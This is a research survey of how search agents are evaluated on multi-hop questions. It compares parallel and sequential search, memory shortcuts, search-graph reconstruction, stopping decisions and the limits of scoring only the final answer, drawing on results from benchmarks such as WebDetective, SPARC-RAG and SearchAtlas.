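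Another of their results suggests that accuracy on these questions depends little on parallel search. They trained several agents with different sets of prompts and tested them with 12 new prompts, none of which included an instruction to search in parallel. One agent sent several queries at once on 89% of its turns and answered 51.3% of questions correctly. Another did so on 99% of its turns and scored 50.6%. A third did so on only 2% of its turns and still scored 49.6%, even though a limit of five rounds meant it could rarely make more than about five searches per question. Parallel search was more clearly linked to accuracy on a shopping task, where the best agent that had learned to search in parallel from a changing set of prompts scored 5.6 points higher than the best agent trained with a fixed set.

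The wording of the prompt strongly affected how the agents searched. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained an agent with a single prompt. It searched in parallel on 91% of turns with that prompt, 45% with other prompts that suggested or allowed parallel search, and 2% with prompts that didn't mention it. An agent that rarely searches in parallel on a benchmark may therefore still be able to recognise independent hops.

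### What extra queries cost when the results pile up

MultiSearch, the agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, sends three queries at each step. The results include irrelevant text, so it writes out the useful parts before it continues. Its developers trained versions without some of these features, all from the 3-billion-parameter instruct version of Qwen2.5. The table shows exact-match scores in percent.

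| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query per step | 37.8 | 34.4 | 15.7 | 37.4 |
| Several queries, no merging | 39.3 | 32.8 | 16.3 | 38.6 |
| Several queries with merging | 39.6 | 39.4 | 15.2 | 39.7 |
| Same, with rewards for both | 42.0 | 41.2 | 18.3 | 41.6 |

Without merging, the extra queries raised the average by 1.2 points but lowered the score on 2WikiMultihopQA. Merging raised that score by 6.6 points. On MuSiQue, merging helped only once the training also rewarded it. That reward depends on whether the merged text contains the reference answer, so training with it may have improved the model's reading as well as its searching.

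Some versions searched more often than others. Each query returned three passages, so three queries could bring back nine. Accuracy was highest at three queries per step and fell when the agent sent more. It also fell when each query returned four or more passages.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC-RAG*, found even less benefit from simply adding searches. On 500 MuSiQue questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored an F1 of 13.8 with a single retrieval. Running several searches in parallel left it at 13.8, and adding more rounds lowered it to 12.1. With a 32-billion-parameter model, all three scores were between 10.3 and 10.9. Yang, Deng and colleagues blame "context contamination", in which irrelevant results build up until the model has trouble using the relevant ones.

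SPARC-RAG gives each query a separate branch. In each branch, the model retrieves passages, keeps only the relevant facts and proposes an answer. It then picks the best branch, adds useful facts from the others, and decides whether to search again. This raised F1 on MuSiQue to 24.3 with the smaller model and 36.6 with the larger one. But the system uses many more model calls to filter, compare and check, so parallel search accounts for only part of the gain.

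Yang, Deng and colleagues also compared one, two and four branches. With each increase, the smaller model retrieved a larger share of the annotated paragraphs on both MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, but two branches gave the best balance between F1 and computation. The researchers then trained the smaller model to write queries that together found more of the evidence, and to decide better when to stop. F1 on MuSiQue rose to 32.4, and the average number of tokens across the datasets fell by about 60%. Choosing queries that find different evidence and stopping in time can therefore help more than adding a branch.

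### Fewer rounds, lower cost, wider coverage and higher accuracy

The next table shows what each comparison keeps equal. The SPARC-RAG row refers to the simple parallel version, without branches that filter and check.

| Comparison | Starting model | Training data | Number of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HybridDeepSearcher and earlier agents | Different | Different | Different |
| ParallelSearch and Search-R1 | Same | Same | Different |
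| The two agents in *CHART* | Same | Same | Almost the same |
| MultiSearch with one or several queries | Same | Same | Different |
| SPARC-RAG's single and parallel retrieval | Same | No extra training | Different |

Strong evidence shows that parallel search saves rounds. For independent hops, the saving follows almost by definition. The two agents in *CHART* show that it can be large even on a mixed set of questions. *Flash-Searcher*, which plans its searches as a dependency graph and runs independent branches in parallel, reports up to 35% fewer steps than other agent systems.

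How much parallel search saves depends on whether one counts searches, tokens or time. In *CHART*, the number of searches hardly changed, so a fee per search would add up to about the same amount, but the parallel agent read 60% fewer tokens. On parallel questions, ParallelSearch cut the time per question by about 8% for the instruct version and 13% for the base version, which is less than its lower number of model calls would suggest. A wider search raises the cost when it adds searches, as in SPARC-RAG, instead of running the same number in fewer rounds.

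Coverage was wider in Ko and colleagues' results and in SPARC-RAG's tests with more branches. Neither comparison kept the number of searches equal, so an agent that sent as many queries one at a time might have found just as much. It might also have found more, since it could use each result to improve the next query.

The case that parallel search raises accuracy is the weakest. *CHART* has the only comparison here that controls for the model, the training data and the number of searches, and its result rests on six questions. Parallel search probably raises accuracy when an agent has a tight limit on rounds, because an agent that can send only one query per round may run out of rounds before it has looked up every item on a list. Without such a limit, the advantage would have to come from something else, such as a shorter conversation that helps the model keep track of the evidence.

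### What sequential questions still require

Within a single hop, MultiSearch can add queries that reword or broaden the original, which helps if a page describes Billy Giles's place of death in different words. But parallel search can't reduce the depth of a question, so the annotated path for Giles still takes three rounds.

A limit on rounds can therefore hurt a parallel agent on long chains. In *CHART*, the parallel agent had five rounds and the other had 25. If a chain has six hops and each needs its own round, only the agent with 25 rounds can finish it by searching. When Ko and colleagues raised the round limit for HybridDeepSearcher, its F1 on 50 BrowseComp questions rose to 1.8 times its starting value.

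An agent must also judge whether an intermediate answer is good enough to build on. When Yang, Deng and colleagues trained SPARC-RAG to decide when to stop, they gave extra weight to cases where it accepted a wrong answer, because the agent cannot correct the answer after stopping. Increasing this weight made the agent search for longer and improved its F1 on MuSiQue. On the shorter questions in 2WikiMultihopQA, a very high weight slightly lowered the score because the agent kept searching after it had enough evidence. Before this training, the larger model was more likely than the smaller one to accept a wrong answer.

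A newer benchmark suggests that passing a result from one step to the next remains difficult. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) introduces 380 questions that require both a web search and a database query. In the first kind of question, the agent needs a result from one source before it can query the other. In the second, it can query both independently and then find what the results have in common. Current agents did substantially worse on the first kind.

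*HybridResearcher* (2026) reports how an agent trained on such tasks did on 40 hard questions of each kind. Over eight attempts, the agent correctly answered an average of 37.2% of the parallel questions, 31.6% of those that required searching the web first and using the result in a database query, and 12.8% of those that required starting with the database. The two sequential scores differ by 18.8 percentage points, while the higher one is only 5.6 points below the parallel score, so having to search in sequence can't be the only reason for the lowest score. It may, for example, be harder to turn a precise database value into a good web query than to look up a name from a web page in a table.

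## Whether a correct answer shows that the agent adapted its search

When a question needs several lookups and some depend on earlier results, a correct answer suggests that the agent adapted its search by using one result to decide what to look up next. This inference depends on the assumption that an agent that doesn't adapt would rarely get the answer right.

Suppose that half of all runs are adaptive, that 80% of those end in a correct answer, and that a share c of the other runs do too. The probability that a correct answer came from an adaptive run is then

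0.8 / (0.8 + c).

If c is 5%, this probability is 94%. If c is 40%, about what Gemini 1.5 Pro scored closed-book on FRAMES, the probability is only 67%, not much higher than the 50% assumed before seeing the answer.

An agent can answer correctly without adapting its search, either by using facts its model learned in training or by following a plan made in advance. If the question lists the hops in order, the only adaptation the agent needs is to copy each result into the next query.

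### Facts the model already knows

*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models without retrieval on the 3,869 questions it used to compare search agents. A DeepSeek model gave exactly the right answer to 36.7% of them and Qwen3-32B to 18.6%. The researchers chose Qwen3-32B to write every agent's final answers from the evidence that agent found, because DeepSeek's memory would have hidden differences between the agents. This choice reduces the effect of memory but doesn't remove it, since Qwen3-32B also answered some questions correctly without retrieval.

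A model can know the facts needed to answer a question it has never seen. Most contamination checks search the training data for the benchmark's own text, so they would not flag a model that learned about Belfast and the pound from other text. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) calls reliance on such knowledge "Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence" and argues that conventional checks cannot detect it.

*From Crawled to Published* (2025) examines 34 correct answers for which the system had not retrieved all the annotated hops. In 26 cases, the answer was in the retrieved text, so the system could answer without the missing hops. For example, it correctly answered "What film stars Rose McGowan and features the character of Earl McGraw's daughter?" (*Planet Terror*) after retrieving one of three hops. In the other eight cases, the answer was not in the retrieved text. For example, the system correctly named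 the Mercury Prize as the prize won by a British singer's debut album without having retrieved any of the four hops. It may have remembered the answer, or guessed it, since few British album prizes are well known.

To find how many correct answers needed search, researchers have to compare the closed-book run and the search run question by question. Subtracting one score from the other can undercount these answers, because searching can also make a model abandon an answer it knew. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) measures this loss with a suppression rate, the share of correct closed-book answers that become wrong after repeated retrieval. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly from memory and 60 with search. The scores differ by 20, but if 10 of the original 40 answers become wrong, the suppression rate is 25% and 30 of the 60 correct answers are new.

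### Questions about an invented future

*Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used made-up facts so that the model's memory could not explain a correct answer. Its 1,608 questions use the names of real footballers, car brands, singers and so on, but concern invented events set after the models' training. For each question, a language model wrote a list of small facts that together determine the answer.

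Another language model simulates the search engine and returns four news snippets per query. If the agent searches for one listed fact, such as one attribute of one company, at least one snippet contains that fact. If it searches for several things at once, the snippets contain only noise, so the agent can't find the answer by searching for the whole question.

Chen and colleagues tested models in three settings: with all the facts supplied, with search and advice on how to write queries, and with search alone. The table shows the share of correct answers in each setting, followed by the share of facts found and the number of searches per question without advice.

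| Model | Facts supplied (%) | Search with advice (%) | Search alone (%) | Facts found (%) | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindWatcher 32B | 85.0 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 34.9 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 33.2 | 19.2 | 8.6 |
| MiniMax-m2.1 | 82.5 | 40.0 | 31.8 | 28.3 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.0 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 1.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 83.4 | 19.1 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Youtu Agent 7B | 67.9 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

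Most of the models could combine the facts when given them, but found only a small part of them by searching. Qwen3-32B was the best at combining supplied facts, yet it made about two searches per question whether the question depended on a few facts or more than ten. It evidently did not adjust how much it searched to what it had found.

Youtu Agent 7B found less than 1% of the facts but still answered 5.5% of the questions correctly, probably because some questions have only a few plausible answers. This rough estimate of how often guessing works is far below the closed-book scores on FRAMES, so a correct answer in this invented world is much better evidence of a successful search than a correct answer on FRAMES.

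Chen and colleagues also found that queries became less productive during long runs. About 32% of GPT-5's first queries matched a fact, but the cumulative share later fell to between 22% and 24%. They conclude that agents don't learn to write better queries from the ones that succeed. The share may also have fallen because the easiest facts come first, although the large gains from advice suggest that poor queries are part of the problem. The artificial search engine also lowers the scores, since a real one can often return something useful for a query about two things.

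### Questions that give away the path

Song, Liu and colleagues argue in *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) that most multi-hop questions contain hints about how to search. A path hint lists the hops in the question, as in "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" The agent only has to follow them. A specification hint describes the answer through several conditions, and the agent has to find someone who meets them all. For example, the same man could be described as a radio presenter and former footballer who is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007.

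By these definitions, the currency question about Billy Giles and the Billboard question both contain path hints, and many FRAMES questions with multiple constraints contain specification hints. These questions can still require an agent to use names from one result in the next query, but the agent rarely has to work out which connection to follow.

Song and colleagues therefore built WebDetective, a benchmark of 200 questions without either kind of hint. One is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" The intended path goes from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and finally to her husband, Graham Cornes.

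Normally an agent could find the father on Kane's own page. To prevent this, the researchers took questions that a single Wikipedia page answers, removed the direct link to the answer, and had a program find the shortest remaining route through Wikipedia's links. They kept a question only if a strong model couldn't answer it from memory, could answer it with all the evidence on the route, and failed again when any one piece was missing. People then checked the remaining questions, which have two to four hops.

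During the test, agents search a version of Wikipedia that masks the names along the route. If v₀ is the starting page and v₁, v₂ and so on are the names that follow,

vᵢ is visible only on the page of vᵢ₋₁.

WebDetective masks names in the pages while the agent is searching, so the agent can see "Chad Cornes" only on Kane's page and "Nicole Cornes" only on Chad's. MuSiQue's filter masked earlier answers in the questions to select which questions to keep.

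Agents can reach a correct answer by a valid route other than the annotated one, or fill gaps from memory. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore make a weaker claim in the conference version of their paper than in the first version, where they concluded that a correct answer guarantees that the agent found the whole path. For example, one question asks which compilation album contains the Belle and Sebastian song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The annotated route goes through the single that included the song, but an agent can also find the album through the band's discography.

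WebDetective scores search, synthesis and refusal separately. The researchers determine whether an agent had all the facts by checking which pages it opened, then asking the model separately about each fact missing from those pages, for example by having it complete "Kane Cornes has brother". The search score also gives credit for a correct answer reached in fewer hops by combining search with memory. The synthesis score is an F1 for turning sufficient facts into a correct answer, and the refusal score is an F1 for declining to answer when, and only when, facts are missing. The table gives results for six of the 25 models, in percent.

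| Model | Search score | Had all the facts | Synthesis | Refusal | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 78.0 | 71.0 | 49.4 | 9.4 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 49.6 | 8.9 | 50.5 |
| Grok-4 | 77.5 | 74.0 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 48.5 | 28.6 | 44.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23.5 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 23.6 | 24.0 |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 57.5 | 54.5 | 19.5 | 54.0 | 13.5 |

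These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. But they show that a single accuracy figure can miss large differences between models. GPT-5 and Grok-4 gave the same share of correct answers, but Grok-4 was much better at recognising when it lacked the facts.

GPT-OSS-120B answered 24% of the questions correctly but had all the facts for only 16%, even counting facts it could recall when asked directly. At least a third of its correct answers therefore came without the full set of facts. Under the search score, most of these answers count as efficient use of memory, but a researcher who wants to know whether the agent discovered the path to the answer would call many of them shortcuts.

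### Searches planned from the question alone

Some questions need several lookups but no adaptation. For example, the FRAMES question about Punxsutawney Phil and the MuSiQue question about *Batman: Under the Red Hood* both name everything the agent has to look up, so it can plan every query in advance.

Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, tested how much of the required evidence a model can find on MuSiQue when it plans all its searches in advance. They trained Qwen3-8B to write search questions one at a time, and it found about 90% of the evidence when it could see the search results. When it had to plan all its questions from the original request, it found 4.3 percentage points less in one training run and 6.4 points less in another, so planning in advance seems to have preserved most of its coverage.

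This may be because the model searched only the 20 paragraphs that MuSiQue supplies with each question. Each search returned five of them, so four searches with no overlap would return all 20, whatever the dependency graph. The trained model made 4.2 searches on average. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few paragraphs, most of the dependencies between hops don't control what an agent can retrieve. A fixed plan would probably do much worse if the model searched all of Wikipedia, where a vague query about a country's currency could return pages on any country.

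Levy and colleagues used a "need graph" to measure coverage and the order of the hops. MuSiQue's later sub-questions refer to earlier answers by number, as in "What is the birthplace of #1?", so a program can read the graph's dependencies directly from the dataset. The agent meets a need when a search returns the annotated paragraph for that hop. The program can therefore check which needs the agent met, how deep they were in the graph, and whether it met any before the needs they depend on, without anyone having to judge the agent's reasoning.

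The last of these measures is how often the agents got ahead of the annotated path. With the number of searches held equal, 17% of the needs that the untrained model met were met before a hop they depended on, compared with 23% for the trained model. The trained model's questions did not skip ahead significantly more often, so the difference came mostly from paragraphs returned by searches for something else.

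### Turning a search log into a graph

WebDetective and MuSiQue's need graphs compare an agent's search with an annotated path. SearchAtlas, a method by Sang and colleagues, instead reconstructs the path the agent took. Its graph has a point for each query and an arrow from one query to another if the first query's results contributed to the second.

A program first extracts the queries, the results and the pages the agent opened. It adds an arrow from the original question to every query that uses one of the question's conditions. A language model then takes each query in turn, with the agent's reasoning and all earlier results, and labels where each new piece of information in the query came from. If several results contain the same fact, the method keeps the smallest set of sources that explains the query.

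The method links the final answer in the same way. It splits the answer into facts, such as names and dates, and draws an arrow to each fact from the queries that found it. If no search result supports a fact, the arrow comes from a point that stands for the model's prior knowledge. The method also draws arrows for retries after a failed search.

To test the method, Sang and colleagues had two people draw graphs for 100 runs and settled disagreements in a joint review. The automatic graphs matched the human ones with an average F1 of 0.860, calculated over arrows instead of words. F1 was highest, at 0.957, for arrows from the original question. It was only 0.769 for arrows that show one result feeding a later query or the answer, and these matter most for judging whether a search was adaptive.

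The expected shape depends on the question. For a sequential question, most of the evidence should form a single chain. For a parallel one, most results should lead straight to the answer. SearchAtlas measures these shapes using the arrows that carry evidence and lie on some path to the answer:

directness = arrows that end at the answer / all such arrows

concentration = arrows on the longest path to the answer / all such arrows.

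For the Billy Giles question, a search without detours has three arrows: from the place of death to the part of the UK, from there to the currency, and from the currency to the answer. All three lie on the longest path, and one ends at the answer. If the agent also looks up Northern Irish banknotes and mentions them in its answer, this adds an arrow from the part of the UK to the banknotes and another from the banknotes to the answer.

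| Search | Arrows | Directness | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billy Giles, no detour | 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Billy Giles, with banknotes | 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Monet and Pissarro | 2 | 2/2 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Five Billboard songs | 10 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 2/10 = 0.20 |

The Billy Giles search without a detour has the ideal concentration for a sequential question, and the search on the two painters has the ideal directness for a parallel one. A perfect search for the Billboard question has neither, because five arrows go from the list to the songs and five go from the songs to the answer. Half of the arrows therefore end at songs instead of the answer, and no path contains more than two arrows. To use these measures on FanOutQA, researchers would need a different ideal shape for questions that combine a list with parallel lookups.

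### What the graphs predict

Sang and colleagues ran five agents on 150 sequential questions from BrowseComp, 70 parallel questions from WebWalker, and 25 of each type from DeepSearchQA, for 1,350 runs in total. They did not use MuSiQue, FanOutQA or FRAMES. They combined measures of the graph's shape, whether the question's conditions appear on the path to the answer, and how much the answer relies on prior knowledge.

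They then measured how well the combined score separated correct runs from incorrect ones using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The averages for the four sets of questions ranged from 0.840 to 0.856, compared with 0.714 to 0.771 for shape alone.

On BrowseComp, counting the conditions that appeared anywhere in the agent's queries separated correct from incorrect runs no better than chance (0.459). Counting only those on the graph's main path to the answer separated them better (0.764). An agent can therefore mention every condition in its searches and still base its answer on something else.

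Sang and colleagues also used the combined score to predict whether each answer was correct, and 77.6% of the predictions were right. When GPT-5.2 read the complete logs, 73.8% of its predictions were right. Always predicting "wrong" would have been right 58% of the time, because 42% of the answers were correct.

These results show that well-organised searches tend to end in correct answers, but they don't show that the score identifies adaptive searches. To test that, researchers would need people to label runs as adaptive or not, independently of whether the answer was right. Sang and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the score and the outcome disagreed, and in 68 a high-scoring search ended in a wrong answer. In one, the agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic. Each query followed from the last, but the agent kept collecting evidence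 about Mars and Silk Sonic instead of changing course when some of it contradicted the question.

In the other 32 cases, a low-scoring search ended in a correct answer. Some of these agents relied on unverified memory, which supports the concern that a correct answer may not show that the agent adapted its search. Others found the answer through many near-identical queries, which is wasteful but may still have been adaptive.

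### Testing each hop separately

A graph reconstructed from a log doesn't show which hop was too hard for the agent. *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,305 questions that can test this, because each longer question comes with the shorter ones it was built from. One series starts by asking which type of church existed in Amherst, Australia, by 1857. The two-hop version asks for the theology associated with that church (Arminianism), the three-hop version for the Dutch theologian behind it (Jacobus Arminius), and the four-hop version for the city where he preached on the Epistle to the Romans (Amsterdam).

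Each series begins either with a chain, which the paper calls inference, or with a comparison of two things. GPT-5's judged accuracy fell from 70.0% with two hops to 39.3% with four on the chains, and from 88.1% to 45.3% on questions that start with a comparison. The longer comparison questions add sequential hops, so that second drop doesn't show that wider questions are harder.

For the four-hop chains, the longest version that GPT-5 answered correctly had 2.4 hops on average. This suggests where the difficulty starts, but the model answered each version in a separate run, so it may have failed at a different hop on the full question. A model could also skip hops, for example by already knowing that Methodist churches have links to Arminius.

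You and colleagues also counted the steps in each run. On four-hop chains, GPT-5 took 4.5 steps on average when it was right and 8.3 when it was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 took 4.2 when it was right and only 2.8 when it was wrong. A wrong answer can therefore follow too little searching or a long search that went off course.

You et al. conclude that most models treat their first plan as fixed and can't revise it when a result contradicts it. The step counts alone don't establish this, because eight steps might be four repetitions of a bad plan or four serious attempts to replace it. They also give a more convincing example, in which the agent added a condition that wasn't in the question, about the first professional team a player faced, and its later searches continued from that mistake.

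### Changing the evidence to see if the agent responds

A more direct test of adaptation is to change the evidence an agent receives and check whether its behaviour changes. Levy and colleagues did this by hiding the retrieved evidence from their trained model while it wrote its queries. Its coverage on MuSiQue fell by 8.4 to 8.7 points, so its queries depended on the results. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, hiding the evidence made no detectable difference because the model wrote little more than one query.

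In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested whether agents could recover from a mistake. They recorded wrong answers that a model had given to BrowseComp-Plus questions without access to documents, put one of these answers into the conversation, and varied the evidence. Giving the agent the decisive passage instead of an irrelevant one raised accuracy by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Both agents therefore responded to evidence, although the test covered only about 25 questions for each.

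When Pagadala and colleagues placed the right page at the top of the first search results, the agents often left it unopened. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the limit and gave no answer, even though the decisive passage was already in its context. In a larger test without search, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points when its earlier wrong answer appeared in the conversation as a confident statement, although the supporting passages stayed the same. Scoring only the answers would not distinguish between these failures.

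### Deciding when to stop

An agent that adapts its stopping should be much more likely to stop when it has all the evidence than when something is missing. Levy and colleagues used MuSiQue's need graphs to measure how often agents stop in each case. The table gives results for 132 development questions. "Imitation" is the first stage of their training, in which the model copies good decisions. The last row is one of two final versions of the model.

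| Version of Qwen3-8B | Stopped when it had everything (%) | Continued when evidence was missing (%) | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 15.3 | 96.4 | 6.3 |
| Imitation | 95.1 | 86.8 | 3.1 |
| Final version | 42.7 | 94.2 | 4.2 |

The prompted model asked another question 96.4% of the time when evidence was missing and 84.7% of the time when it had all the evidence it needed, so its decision to stop hardly depended on what it had found. After imitation training, the model almost always stopped once it had all the evidence, but it also stopped too soon more often. A short correct answer from any of the three versions would not show this difference in when they stop searching.

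Researchers can also isolate the agent's decision to stop by fixing the number of search rounds. In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared an agent that had to search for exactly one, two or three rounds with one that chose when to stop, using the same 175 questions from expert discussion forums. The agent could write new queries based on earlier results in both setups, so only the stopping was different.

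A model judge rated each answer from 1 to 5. For the runs where the agent chose, Zhao, Wei and colleagues also calculated a reward that subtracts value for each extra round R:

reward = quality × e^(−0.05 × (R − 1)).

The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini with the best search system tested. The rewards for fixed rounds come from applying the same formula to the published quality scores.

| Rounds | Quality | Reward |
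|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 4.26 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 4.31 | 3.90 |
| Agent's choice (5.1 on average) | 4.43 | 3.65 |

Letting the agent choose how many rounds to search gave the best answers but the lowest reward, because under this formula the penalty for extra rounds outweighed the gain in quality. A smaller penalty could reverse the reward ranking. The comparison can't show whether the agent used its extra rounds on the questions that needed them, since the fixed runs stop at three. A fixed run of five rounds would separate the benefit of choosing well from the benefit of searching more.

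### The case for scoring only the answer

Answer scores are easy to compute. Checking a short answer takes one string comparison or one call to a model judge, whereas SearchAtlas has to trace the sources of every query, and some agents make more than a hundred. Answer scores are also fairly objective, because they don't depend on a researcher's idea of how the agent should have searched. Song and colleagues had to accept routes other than the one they annotated, and SearchAtlas has no suitable ideal shape for the Billboard question.

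Most importantly, users want the answer. Someone who asks which currency people use in Belfast will usually not mind if the agent answers from memory. Penalising the agent for not searching would make it slower without making the answer more accurate.

An answer score is objective only if the reference answer is correct and complete, and some MuSiQue questions have several valid answers. Users also want the agent's later answers to be right. An agent that remembers a country's currency and seldom checks it will keep giving the old one after the country changes it. A benchmark with fixed questions and old reference answers can even reward the outdated answer.

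Answer scores can also fail to reflect real improvements in search. When Levy and colleagues let each model decide when to stop, their training raised evidence coverage on MuSiQue from 81.6% to 91.2%, but answer F1 rose only from 41.1 to 43.6, which could be due to chance. They estimated that the extra evidence should raise F1 by about 4.3 points, but their 200 questions could detect only a difference of at least 4.7, so the result doesn't show that the evidence was useless.

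Most answer scores also don't distinguish a wrong answer from a refusal to answer. GPT-5 and Grok-4 each answered 50.5% of WebDetective's questions correctly, but Grok-4 was better at declining to answer when it lacked the facts. A user who can't check the answer is much better off being told that the search failed than being given a confident wrong answer.
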